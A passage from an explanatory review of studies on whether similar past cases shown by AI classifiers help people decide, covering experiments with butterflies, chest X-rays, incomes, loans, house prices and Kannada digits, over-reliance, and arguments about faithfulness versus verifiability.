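In the butterfly experiment, the human-compatible representation had 50 numbers and the classification-trained one had 512. Liu and colleagues chose these sizes because they did well in earlier tests, and the classification-trained version had done better at the larger size in the simulation. This makes it a reasonable comparison between the best available version of each. But it can't show how much of the 34.8-point gain came from the triplets and how much from the difference in size, especially as the simulation used to choose the versions predicted people's answers poorly.

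The researchers also chose among the trained versions partly by their scores on the test images, and participants then judged butterflies from the same set. This could make the results look better than they would on new images. But they selected both kinds of representation this way, so much of the effect should cancel out, and it is unlikely to account for a 35-point gap.

The very small p-values account for differences between participants, but not for how the results might change with other images or if the networks were retrained and retrieved different cases. In each neutral group, the 30 butterfly participants judged cases for the same 40 images. If, as a rough worst case, everyone agreed on every image, each group would provide only 40 independent results, and the margin of error would be about 15 points for the 60.5% and 7 points for the 95.3%. The advantage of the human-compatible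 cases would still be clear, but the finding that classification-trained cases are worse than random ones would be much less certain.

### Missing comparisons

No group worked without cases, so the experiments show that some cases are more useful than others, but not how much any of them improves on a person's own judgment. People might tell butterflies from moths better unaided than they did with the classification-trained cases, or even as well as they did with the human-compatible ones. Laypeople probably know less about X-rays, but the participants first saw a short page showing where the lungs and heart are, and the experiments did not measure how well they would have done with that page alone.

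The results also give no evidence of complementary performance. The classification-trained butterfly model was right on 97.5% of the test images, and all the X-ray models were right on at least 95%. With neutral support, people were wrong on about 21 of every 100 X-rays, while someone who always accepted the model's answer would have been wrong on 3 to 5. The best human score on butterflies, 97.8%, was practically the same as the model's and came from persuasive support, which steers people towards the model's answer. The butterfly model made only one error in 40 images, so people had almost no room to improve on it.

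High accuracy in the persuasive groups doesn't show whether people would resist a wrong prediction. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for images the model got right and images it got wrong. The model got only about one image wrong in the butterfly test set, too few to measure over-reliance. The classification-trained model would have made roughly 17 errors on the approximately 630 test X-rays, enough for at least a rough estimate if participants saw them all.

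The experiment's most important omission for the question of faithfulness is a group that saw cases from the similarity-only network. Both representations tested belonged to a working classifier, and the nearest neighbours in each were faithful to that classifier in the sense of nearness, so the results can't show whether people would do better or worse with cases chosen purely to look similar. Liu and colleagues left the similarity-only network out because it can't predict labels and so, they argue, can't identify which examples belong to the predicted class. But neutral support needs only the recorded labels of the training images, and the researchers had already used this network for neutral support in the insect simulation.

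### Laypeople, two classes and quick decisions

The median butterfly session lasted 3 minutes and 53 seconds, including the instructions and 42 questions, two of which were attention checks. That is less than 6 seconds per question. Such quick decisions favor a system that makes resemblance obvious at a glance, but that advantage may be smaller for a doctor who studies each image carefully.

Both tasks had only two classes, so neutral support needed two cases. A doctor looking at a chest X-ray may be considering several diseases, and comparing a case for each would take longer. More classes would also give the system more chances to show a misleading lookalike.

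Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may judge images by superficial features and lack the knowledge to notice the important ones. They expect their representation to still be more useful to experts than the classification-trained one, but they did not test this. A radiologist could draw on her own knowledge, so she would probably rely less than a crowdworker on which of two X-rays looks more similar overall. Liu's thesis still describes use by experts as the goal, but the chapter adds no study with experts and no new data on either task.

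## Whether cases help people decide in other experiments

Participants in the butterfly and X-ray experiments saw no prediction from a model, so they could not over-rely on one. In other experiments, participants see a prediction with cases beside it, and researchers measure how often participants accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. The results are mixed and seem to depend on how the system chose the cases and which labels it showed with them.

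### Nearest cases by input features

The simplest way to find similar cases is to compare the inputs directly, without using a model's representation. Chen, Liao and colleagues did this for two tasks in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). In one, participants read a profile with a person's age, education, occupation and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they read an online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The models were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. On test data, they correctly predicted 80.8% of the incomes and 75.4% of the professions.

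Each participant did one of the tasks. They first judged 16 examples alone, then again with the model's prediction. For eight of the examples, they also saw the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction. For the other eight, they saw feature scores, which estimate how much each attribute or word counted towards the prediction. Chen and colleagues deliberately included six examples that the model got wrong, so its accuracy in the experiment was 62.5%.

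| Task | Person alone | With feature scores | With nearest cases | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | **71.1%** | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | **71.2%** | 62.5% |

With cases, people did better than they or the model did alone. Copying the labels of the nearest cases would have scored only 63% and 60%, so participants must have done more than copy. But only 26 people took part, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The gain over working alone had a p-value of 0.07 for incomes and 0.04 for biographies.

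When the model was wrong, people shown feature scores did worse than they had alone, while people shown cases did about as well as they had alone. Cases therefore led to less over-reliance than feature scores did. No group saw only the prediction, so the study can't show whether cases reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

Participants thought aloud, and Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led them to override the model. Some had a strong hunch about the answer, like the participant who ignored the model, knowing that truck drivers who haul private goods can be well paid. Others had views about particular features, and used them to judge whether a case was really similar or whether a difference mattered. Participants also looked for signs that the model was unreliable on examples like the one in front of them, most often that it had misjudged both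 of the cases shown.

Feature scores seemed to weaken people's own hunches. One participant complained that the highlighted words in a biography made them "think less". In the income task, people with feature scores switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one eight times, and in five of these they said that they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. Cases were easier to ignore, and people sometimes learned something new from them. One participant changed an answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after learning from a case that an organisation in the biography had to do with teaching.

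The published counts also show how much the results depended on seeing the model's mistakes. The next table combines both tasks, counting only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong.

| Shown with the wrong prediction | Decisions | Person right when alone | Person right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 78 | 40% | 21% |
| Two cases, the model wrong on both | 23 | 65% | 87% |
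| Two cases, the model right on at least one | 55 | 42% | 25% |

People almost always rejected the model's prediction when it had misjudged both cases. Otherwise, their accuracy fell about as far as it did with feature scores. Nearly all the protection against over-reliance therefore came from the 23 decisions where the model had misjudged both cases. Two misjudged cases were also a reliable sign of a wrong prediction, because they never occurred in the 130 decisions where the model was right. However, the numbers are small, and people working alone were already more accurate on those 23 decisions, so they may have been easier examples.

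The complementary performance may not carry over to ordinary use, where the model would be wrong less often. On incomes, people with cases were right 90.8% of the time when the model was right and 38.5% of the time when it was wrong. At the model's usual accuracy, the same behaviour would give

$$0.808\times 90.8\%+0.192\times 38.5\%\approx 81\%$$

which is what the model scores alone. The same calculation for biographies gives about 76%, against 75.4% for the model. People might of course behave differently with a model that made fewer mistakes. Nevertheless, the advantage over the model seems to come largely from the decision to include so many of its errors.

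### Cases labelled with the model's predictions

Two years later, a larger study with a similar way of choosing cases found no clear benefit. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each described by eleven attributes. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation: the three nearest cases, feature scores, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals (altered versions of the application that would change the model's answer).

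Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. The model was right on five of those eight, the same 62.5% as in the earlier study. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the study's threshold of 0.01. Feature scores (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came closer than cases did. The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect, and people agreed with the model more often when that confidence was high.

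Cau and Spano modelled their cases on those of Chen and colleagues, but they describe showing the model's prediction for each case and don't mention showing the true label. If they left the labels out, that could explain the different result. As in the earlier X-ray example, someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell that it got a similar case wrong. If it made the same mistake on all three neighbours, its new answer would look consistent with them. Cau and Spano expected that people might go along with the most common prediction among the neighbours.

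The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The loan participants had little experience with such decisions, whereas most of Chen and colleagues' participants had graduate degrees and often used machine learning. The loan participants also saw the model's confidence, which may have mattered more to them than the cases. With only eight applications in the main session, a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

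Earlier findings on cases had also been negative. Chen and colleagues discuss a study by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations did worse than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on a model. Participants saw one example from the class the model predicted and one from another class, which resembles neutral decision support with the prediction added. But the model had classified all the examples correctly, so participants never saw it make a mistake on a similar case. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the difference, and add that the examples may often not have been very similar. Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock-trading study that Cau worked on. When the model was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with examples than with feature scores or rules.

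### Classifiers that compare parts of images

All of these systems chose their cases after the model had made its prediction. The cases can instead produce the prediction, as in the wrappers described earlier. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduced two image classifiers that predict from cases in this way, comparing parts of images as well as whole images.

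1. Use a neural network's representations to find the 50 training images most similar to the new image.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 49 patches and match patches of the new image with patches of each training image.
3. Rank the 50 images again, using only the five best pairs of patches for each.
4. Return the most common label among the top 20.

The user sees up to five of these top images from the predicted class, with the matching patches marked. In one example, an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier labels a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute, because both kinds of photograph show clouds in a blue sky. A classifier that compares patches matches parts of the animal and labels it correctly. Comparing patches reduced accuracy slightly on ordinary photographs, from 76.1% for a standard network to 74.9% and 74.4% for the two new classifiers. On photographs altered to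 make the network label them "toaster", accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.4% and 59.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the explanations on 354 people with everyday photographs and 355 with photographs of birds. Each participant saw 30 images, each with a predicted label and the model's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. The researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The marked patches were more useful than ordinary nearest-neighbour explanations, and helped people reject wrong predictions more accurately than any other method tested, including the same images without the marks.

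This is good evidence that showing people which parts of two images match helps them. It is weaker evidence that making cases faithful helps, because the ordinary nearest-neighbour explanations also showed images that had counted towards the prediction. Both displays were therefore faithful in the sense of determination, although neither showed all the images that counted. The displays also came from different classifiers, which made different mistakes. Only people who answered every validation question correctly could take the main test, so the participants were a selected group.

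Nguyen and colleagues report that people and models together were more accurate than either alone, and describe this as a first for these two tasks. To achieve this, they had the model label the images on which it was confident and had people judge its answers on the rest. A hospital could divide X-rays the same way, but this would not show that a doctor who reads every X-ray with the model's help does better than the model alone.

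### Adjusting a case along the model's function

A past case often differs from the new one in several ways, and the user has to guess how much each difference matters. Property valuers deal with this by finding a similar house that has been sold, called a comparable, and raising or lowering its price to account for each difference. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, use a trained model to calculate these adjustments.

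In their example, the new house has 910 square feet of living space, is in condition 4 and lies 2.34 miles from downtown. One comparable house, with a recorded price of $600,000, is larger, in slightly worse condition and a little farther from downtown. The system changes the comparable's attributes one at a time until it matches the new house.

| Step | Change in price | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|
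| Recorded price of the comparable | | $600,000 |
| Reduce living space from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Improve condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Reduce distance from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

Rounding explains the $100 discrepancy at the second step. A second comparable starts at $710,000 and ends at $662,300. The system averages the two results, giving slightly more weight to the second house because it is more similar, and displays an estimate of $620,200. A user can also question individual steps. For example, few valuers would believe that moving a house 0.05 miles closer to downtown adds $44,800.

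A simpler version assumes that each attribute changes the price at a constant rate, such as a fixed amount per square foot, but real prices and most models don't work this way. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a series of short straight segments to the model's predictions along the path from the old house to the new one. This path, which they call a trace, minimizes a weighted sum of five losses.

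$$L=\lambda_F L_F+\lambda_S L_S+\lambda_D L_D+\lambda_M L_M+\lambda_E L_E$$

The faithfulness loss $L_F$ is the gap between the trace and the model's predictions. To keep the trace readable, the other four losses penalize changing many attributes at once ($L_S$), changing the same attribute repeatedly ($L_D$), reversing direction ($L_M$) and taking very uneven steps ($L_E$). Giving these four losses more weight made the trace easier to follow but less faithful.

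Faithfulness here means that the explanation's estimate is close to the model's prediction. None of the four senses defined earlier matches this exactly. The closest is predictive value, but here a calculation takes the place of the observer. The gain in faithfulness comes from the adjustments, because the comparables are the same houses with or without them.

It is easier to see why such adjustments might improve decisions if the trace follows the model perfectly. Let $f$ be the model, $s$ the new house, $c$ the comparable and $y_c$ its recorded price. The adjusted price is then

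$$y_c+\big[f(s)-f(c)\big]=f(s)+\big[y_c-f(c)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the model's prediction for the new house plus its error on the comparable house. In the example, the model predicts $504,600 for the new house and $554,400 for the first comparable, which is $45,600 too low, so a perfect trace would end at $550,200. The adjustment corrects the mistake if the model undervalues both houses for the same reason, but passes it on to the user if the model is wrong only about the new house.

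In this example, the first actual trace ends at $570,700 instead of $550,200, and the second ends at $662,300 instead of $584,600. On average, though, estimates from traces were closer to both the model's predictions and the recorded values than estimates from unadjusted comparables or fixed-rate adjustments were.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries and to give a range that they were 90% confident would contain the true value. Each participant saw comparables alone, with a straight-line formula fitted to them, with fixed-rate adjustments, or with traces. People who saw traces made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than those who saw the other displays. Two comparables worked better than one, but errors rose when the number went from three to four.

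In this study, the most faithful explanation also led to the most accurate decisions. But fixed-rate adjustments were more faithful than plain comparables too, and they did not significantly reduce people's errors. A simpler explanation for the benefit of traces may be that participants copied the estimate on the screen, which was most accurate when it was based on traces. One person in a preliminary study said they checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the displayed price.

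Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-reliance or compare people's estimates with the model's, so the study can't show complementary performance. Participants rated the displays about equally helpful. Some people in the preliminary study found the traces overwhelming, and a property professional warned that the houses in the middle of a trace are hypothetical and have no market price.

### Cases chosen to represent a class

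When a model is wrong, a case that closely resembles the new example can make the mistake look reasonable. Suppose a model reads a badly written "4" as a "9". The most similar "9" in the training images will probably be badly written too, and a user who sees it may conclude that the model is right. A typical "9" would make the mistake easier to see.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with digits from the Kannada script of southern India, which their participants were not expected to know. Their method builds a prototype for each digit from the median value of each pixel across all the training images of that digit. It then estimates which regions of the image most influence the model's prediction, and ranks training images from the predicted class by how much they differ from the prototype in those regions.

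$$L(N)=\sum_i \lVert M_i\odot(N-P_c)\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is a training image, $P_c$ is the prototype of the predicted class $c$, and each $M_i$ is a mask that keeps one important region and sets the rest to zero. The system shows the three images with the lowest values. The new image does not appear in the formula, so if the system ranks the whole class this way, it shows the same three images for every input that the model classifies as that digit.

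The 98 participants judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. One group saw images chosen by this method. The other saw nearest neighbours from the predicted class, with distances weighted by how much each part of the network's representation contributed to its answer. This weighting avoids the problem with the two-coordinate classifier, where an example could seem far away because of a number the classifier ignored.

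| | Nearest neighbours | Representative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the new image | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the prototype | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 means correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions (5 means correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

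People who saw representative cases decided faster and were better at spotting errors, without becoming more suspicious of right answers. The representative cases were farther from the new image, so the more useful cases were less faithful, if faithfulness means nearness. They still depended on the model, because an estimate of how it used the image determined which regions counted.

The improvement was modest. Even with representative cases, the average rating for a wrong prediction was only about half a point below the middle of the scale. No group worked without cases, so it is unclear whether ordinary nearest neighbours helped, made no difference or did harm. Ford and Keane also used only one set of clean, centred digits. A median image summarises a digit reasonably well, but the median of many chest X-rays would probably be a blur.

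### Opinions about cases

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. In Ford and Keane's study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the cases or how much they trusted the system. Both groups found cases more helpful when the prediction was right, even though people most need help when it is wrong.

When Chen and colleagues asked their 26 participants which explanation they preferred, 11 chose feature scores, 10 chose cases and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature scores had made better decisions with cases. In the loan study, 11 people wrote that cases were easy to understand or a quick way to compare applications, and 11 wrote that cases lacked detail or were hard to trust fully. A developer who chose an explanation by asking users which they liked could easily choose one that leads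 to worse decisions.

### Simulated participants

Few experiments with people compare different ways of choosing cases, partly because such experiments are slow and expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models could replace the participants. They adapted five earlier studies of explanations, including the one by Chen and colleagues, ran them on 14 models, and checked whether each model ranked the explanations as people had.

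In the income task, each model judged profiles without help, with a prediction and feature scores, and with a prediction and two nearest cases. Kenny and colleagues compared each model's ranking of these three conditions with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. All 14 models had a positive correlation, and four matched the human ranking exactly. For eight models, the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero.

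This is less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions have only six possible orders. One of the six gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a random order would be positive half the time. The human ranking is also uncertain. It puts working alone (61.1%) above feature scores (60.6%), but that difference is far smaller than the margin of error. A model that reversed only those two would get a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, even though the difference between them may be noise.

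The models were already very accurate on the biography task without help, so an explanation had little room to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the income task.

They also explain when a simulated ranking can be trusted. A language model may overestimate how well people do with every explanation, but it will rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than people's true scores do. Suppose people score 71% with cases and 61% with feature scores, and the model overestimates these by 15 and 20 points. Its estimates are 86% and 81%, so the order is right. If people had scored 64% and 61%, the same errors would give 79% and 81%, and the order would be wrong.

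Simulated participants are therefore least reliable for comparing similar explanations, such as two sets of nearest neighbours from different representations. Image cases add another problem, because a language model's judgements of which images are similar may differ from a person's. Kenny and colleagues expect their method to complement tests with people rather than replace them, for example by narrowing down the explanations to try.

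### Differences that fit the results

The human studies are too different to combine into one estimate of how much cases help. They differ in what they compared cases against, and some did not measure over-reliance.

| Study | Shown with each case | Compared with | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | True label and model's prediction | Working alone, feature scores | Accuracy, over-reliance, preference |
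| Cau and Spano | Model's prediction | Working alone, prediction only, other explanations | Accuracy, agreement with the model, mental effort |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Predicted class and matching patches | Prediction only, ordinary nearest neighbours | Accuracy, rejection of wrong predictions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded value, model's prediction and adjustments | Plain comparables, simpler adjustments | Accuracy, width of range, opinion |
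| Ford and Keane | Predicted class | Ordinary nearest neighbours | Error detection, speed, opinion |

Greater faithfulness does not explain the pattern. It was associated with better decisions in the study of comparables, but Ford and Keane got better decisions from cases that were farther from the new image. Chen and colleagues measured distance between raw inputs, without using the model, and still found a benefit.

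The results better fit the idea that cases help when they make the model's mistakes visible. In the income and biography tasks, people could see that the model had misjudged similar examples. Typical Kannada digits made it easier to see that an image didn't belong to the predicted class. Marked patches let people check whether the model had matched the animal or only the background. The loan study found no such benefit, and its cases apparently showed only the model's answers.

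The kind of task probably matters as well. Someone can compare two digits at a glance, but comparing a loan application with three others means checking dozens of values. Zhang and colleagues' adjustments spare the user some of this checking, which may be why they helped with house prices and salaries. They would help little with digits, where people can already see the differences.

None of these studies varied the labels while keeping the cases the same, so the importance of visible mistakes remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it fairly simply by showing everyone the same predictions and nearest cases, but giving one group the true labels for those cases, another the model's predictions for them, and a third both. If visible mistakes help, the third group should be the best at rejecting wrong predictions, and most of its advantage should be on examples where the model also misjudged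 the cases shown.

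## The argument that useful cases need not be faithful

In the income and biography tasks, Chen and colleagues chose similar cases without looking inside the model, and people still did better with them. If such cases can help, perhaps developers should ask only whether cases are useful, not whether they are faithful to the model. The argument for this has three premises.

1. When someone has a single decision to make, an explanation is there to improve that decision.
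2. It does so by helping the person check the answer.
3. Whether it helps depends on what it shows about the example, not on whether it describes the model's computation.

If all three claims are true, an explanation can fully serve its purpose without being faithful. It doesn't follow that faithfulness is harmful, or that an unfaithful case is always as good as a faithful one.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defends the second and third premises. It argues that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer, and calls faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to this.

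### A single decision

Fok and Weld restrict their claim to "a single isolated decision", in which a model gives advice about one example and a person makes the final choice. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can do, and that developers may need them for debugging or audits. The test of predictive value that Mayne and colleagues propose also looks beyond a single decision, because it concerns predicting the model's answers to other questions, which a doctor deciding about one patient does not need to do.

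The first premise also needs a standard for what counts as a better decision. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only if it leads to better outcomes in a well-defined task, and ask researchers to state that task in advance. They concede that past data can't settle the value of some decisions, such as whether to invest in a start-up unlike any before it. Diagnosing pneumonia fits the premise better, because hospitals have recorded diagnoses for many past patients. But someone may want an explanation for a reason other than making a better decision, like the loan applicant who needs to find an error in her records. The premise doesn't cover her purpose, so the argument can't show that she doesn't need a faithful explanation.

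### Checking a maze

To show why verification matters, Fok and Weld describe a person who must decide whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the model's answer is only "yes", the person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the answer includes a path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the model's path fails, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

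Some problems in computer science are similar. Finding a way to colour a network's points with three colours so that no two connected points match may take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

The drawn path doesn't have to record how the model found it. A program could search backwards from the exit and draw the result forwards, and the path would be just as easy to check. Fok and Weld, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, make a similar point about people, who often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they got the answer, but a listener may still be able to check it. On the other hand, a list of every weight in a large linear model describes the computation exactly but is useless for checking an answer.

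Even in a maze, a path doesn't always help. A path that runs through a wall is invalid, but another route may exist. If someone wants to know which of three exits is closest, a path to one gives little information about the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three would help. Neutral decision support has a similar advantage over justification, because a doctor who sees only a case of pneumonia can't tell whether a healthy chest would look just as similar to the patient's.

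*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested AI explanations in five maze-solving studies with 731 participants. In easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI as much with an explanation as with its prediction alone. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned more money.

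Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. The second premise should therefore require an explanation to make checking easy enough to be worthwhile, not merely possible. The cases in the loan study may not have met this condition, because comparing them took so much work.

The maze experiments also support the third premise. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a simulated AI, so the explanations presumably didn't describe any real model's reasoning, but they still helped.

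### How much verification can add

Even a poor model can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people recognise when it is right. They accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves.

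$$\text{Avery: } 0.1+0.9\times 0.8=82\% \qquad \text{Blake: } 0.1+0.9\times 0.5=55\%$$

The calculation assumes that the images the model gets right are no easier for people than the rest. If Avery would have classified all of those images correctly anyway, the model would add nothing to her score.

Avery and Blake both accept the model's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, yet their final scores differ by 27 points. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging a human-AI team by its overall performance rather than by how often the person is right to accept or reject the model's answer.

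### The evidence from earlier studies

Fok and Weld also compile a table of 29 results from earlier studies, recording whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and model together outperformed either alone. Neither was true in 21 results, and both were true in five. In the other three, the team outperformed both members even though the explanation did not allow verification. People in those studies achieved this with only the model's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may not have contributed.

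The pattern fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results were published. All five successes came from mazes and question answering, while many of the failures came from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The kind of task could explain much of the difference in results.

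The table contains little evidence about cases. One of the three ambiguous results is from the study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people compared matching patches of images. The table lists that study's explanations as nearest neighbours and classifies them as not allowing verification. Another entry, which combined prototypes with maps of important pixels, is among the 21 failures. So the theory's evidence includes no example of cases that let people verify an answer.

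The table also omits the income and biography study, which Fok and Weld cite elsewhere as an example of explanations that revealed a model's errors and led to complementary performance. That result depended heavily on how many wrong predictions the researchers included, but it is still a possible counterexample to the claim that only verification leads to complementary performance.

### What a labelled case can establish

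An old X-ray with a correct diagnosis is evidence of what pneumonia looks like, whether a classifier, a separate similarity model or a colleague found it. This is the strongest reason to apply the argument to cases. People usually use a highlighted region or feature score to understand the model, but a labelled case also records a fact about a patient.

But this fact seldom proves anything about the next patient. Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia, and the system shows the doctor the most similar stored case of pneumonia. She finds it a very good match for 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 30% of those who don't. After a very good match, the probability of pneumonia is

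$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3}\approx 73\%$$

The case has raised the probability of disease from 50%, but more than a quarter of such patients are healthy, so the user is still unsure of the diagnosis, whereas tracing a path through a maze leaves no comparable doubt about whether the path works.

How the system searched also matters. With a much larger collection, it might find a very good match for 95% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without. The same calculation then gives a 51% chance of pneumonia, so the doctor would learn almost nothing from a match, even though every label was correct. To interpret a case, she therefore needs to know roughly how extensive the search was, and a separate similarity model can provide that information as well as the classifier can.

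How much a case helps someone verify an answer also depends on the task. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two explanations that highlight text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to criticise the film. Similarly, a past case could come close to confirming a bird's species if its photograph shows the same distinctive markings as the new one, but it could not confirm whether a borrower will repay a loan, because two people with identical applications may behave differently.

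The second premise also doesn't fit the butterfly and X-ray experiments. Participants saw no prediction to check, but the cases still helped them reach an answer. The premise would be better if it included explanations that help people reach an answer as well as those that help them check one. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options, but they treat these systems as an alternative to the kind of advice their theory covers.

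### Useful information that doesn't explain the model

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises a study that tested more directly whether help has to describe the model. Participants matched a document with the most suitable candidate, as a stand-in for assigning papers to reviewers. One group saw highlights produced by standard methods for explaining a model. Another saw highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents but did not explain the model.

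People made better decisions with the similar passages than with the standard model explanations or the model's score alone. The standard explanations led to worse decisions than the score alone, although most people who saw them believed the highlights had helped. In one example, a standard method failed to highlight that river levels were rising, the detail that distinguished the right candidate from the others.

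This supports the third premise, because the most helpful highlights were about the documents, not the model. It doesn't show that faithfulness caused the worse decisions. The two kinds of highlight marked different text, and people might have done just as well with a faithful explanation that happened to mark the important passages.

Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment with professional fraud analysts at Feedzai, in which three standard methods of explaining the model did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing its score alone. This experiment and the document study both give reason not to assume that an explanation of the model will help, but only the document study compared model explanations with something more useful.

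### Measuring what an explanation is worth

A researcher can also calculate how much a piece of information could improve a decision. Hullman and colleagues do this by imagining a fully rational user, who knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome and always chooses the best action. A signal here is anything the user sees, such as an X-ray, a prediction or a past case. For an action $a$ and a true state of the world $s$, the utility $u(a,s)$ measures how good the result is. The user's expected score with a signal $V$, and with no signal, is

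$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big] \qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

To calculate $R_V$, the researcher finds the best action for each value of the signal and averages the resulting scores. To calculate $R_\varnothing$, the researcher finds the single action that gives the best average score when the user takes it every time. The value of the signal is $R_V-R_\varnothing$.

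Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and scores one point for each correct diagnosis. On her own, she gets 70 right, while the model gets 80 right. An explanation shows her whether the model relied mainly on the lungs or on the edge of the film. It relied mainly on the lungs for 80 X-rays, of which it got 72 right, and on the edge for the other 20, of which it got 8 right. In both groups, half the patients have pneumonia, the doctor is right 70% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the model's.

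| What the user knows | Best strategy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Give the same answer every time | 50 |
| Where the model looked | Give the same answer every time | 50 |
| The model's answer | Follow it | 80 |
| The model's answer and the doctor's reading | Follow the model | 80 |
| Both of these and where the model looked | Follow the doctor's reading on the 20 edge cases and the model on the rest | **86** |

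Knowing where the model looked is worth nothing on its own, because pneumonia is equally common in both groups. It is worth 6 points when added to the model's answer and the doctor's reading. The value of an explanation therefore depends on what else the user knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that the relevant quantity for AI assistance is the joint value of the model's signal and the person's own information.

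The same work points out that a signal can't have negative value for someone who uses it optimally, since that person could ignore it. But real people may misread a signal or give it too much weight. Suppose the explanation is unfaithful and reads "edge of the film" for 20 X-rays chosen at random. A rational user would know it was worthless and still get 80 right. A doctor who believed it would follow her own reading on those 20 and get 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78 right.

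### Why a rational user needs no explanation

Hullman and colleagues prove that a fully rational user who has all the features of an example gains nothing from an explanation computed from those features and the model's prediction. In symbols, if $X$ is the features, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation,

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The user could work out anything in $Z$ from what they already have. This includes cases, because the system uses the new X-ray to select them from a fixed collection of old ones. An old X-ray with its diagnosis adds nothing to what this imaginary user knows, because they already know how often each possible X-ray goes with pneumonia. A real doctor doesn't know this, so she can learn from the case.

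Explanations can therefore help only because people fall short of this ideal. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who can't extract all the information in the features. An explanation may give them a simpler route to the answer. Others have the right information but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the model is right. Hullman and colleagues use this to qualify Fok and Weld's theory. Someone who knows nothing about a task needs an explanation that directly contains information about the answer, but other people can benefit from one that doesn't, if it connects with what they already know.

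The framework provides three measures of what an explanation might add.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Rational user with the features, minus rational user with nothing | 24.2% |
| Potential complementary value | Rational user with the features and people's own estimates, minus rational user with those estimates alone | 9% |
| Behavioural value | Real people with the explanation, minus real people without it | Requires an experiment |

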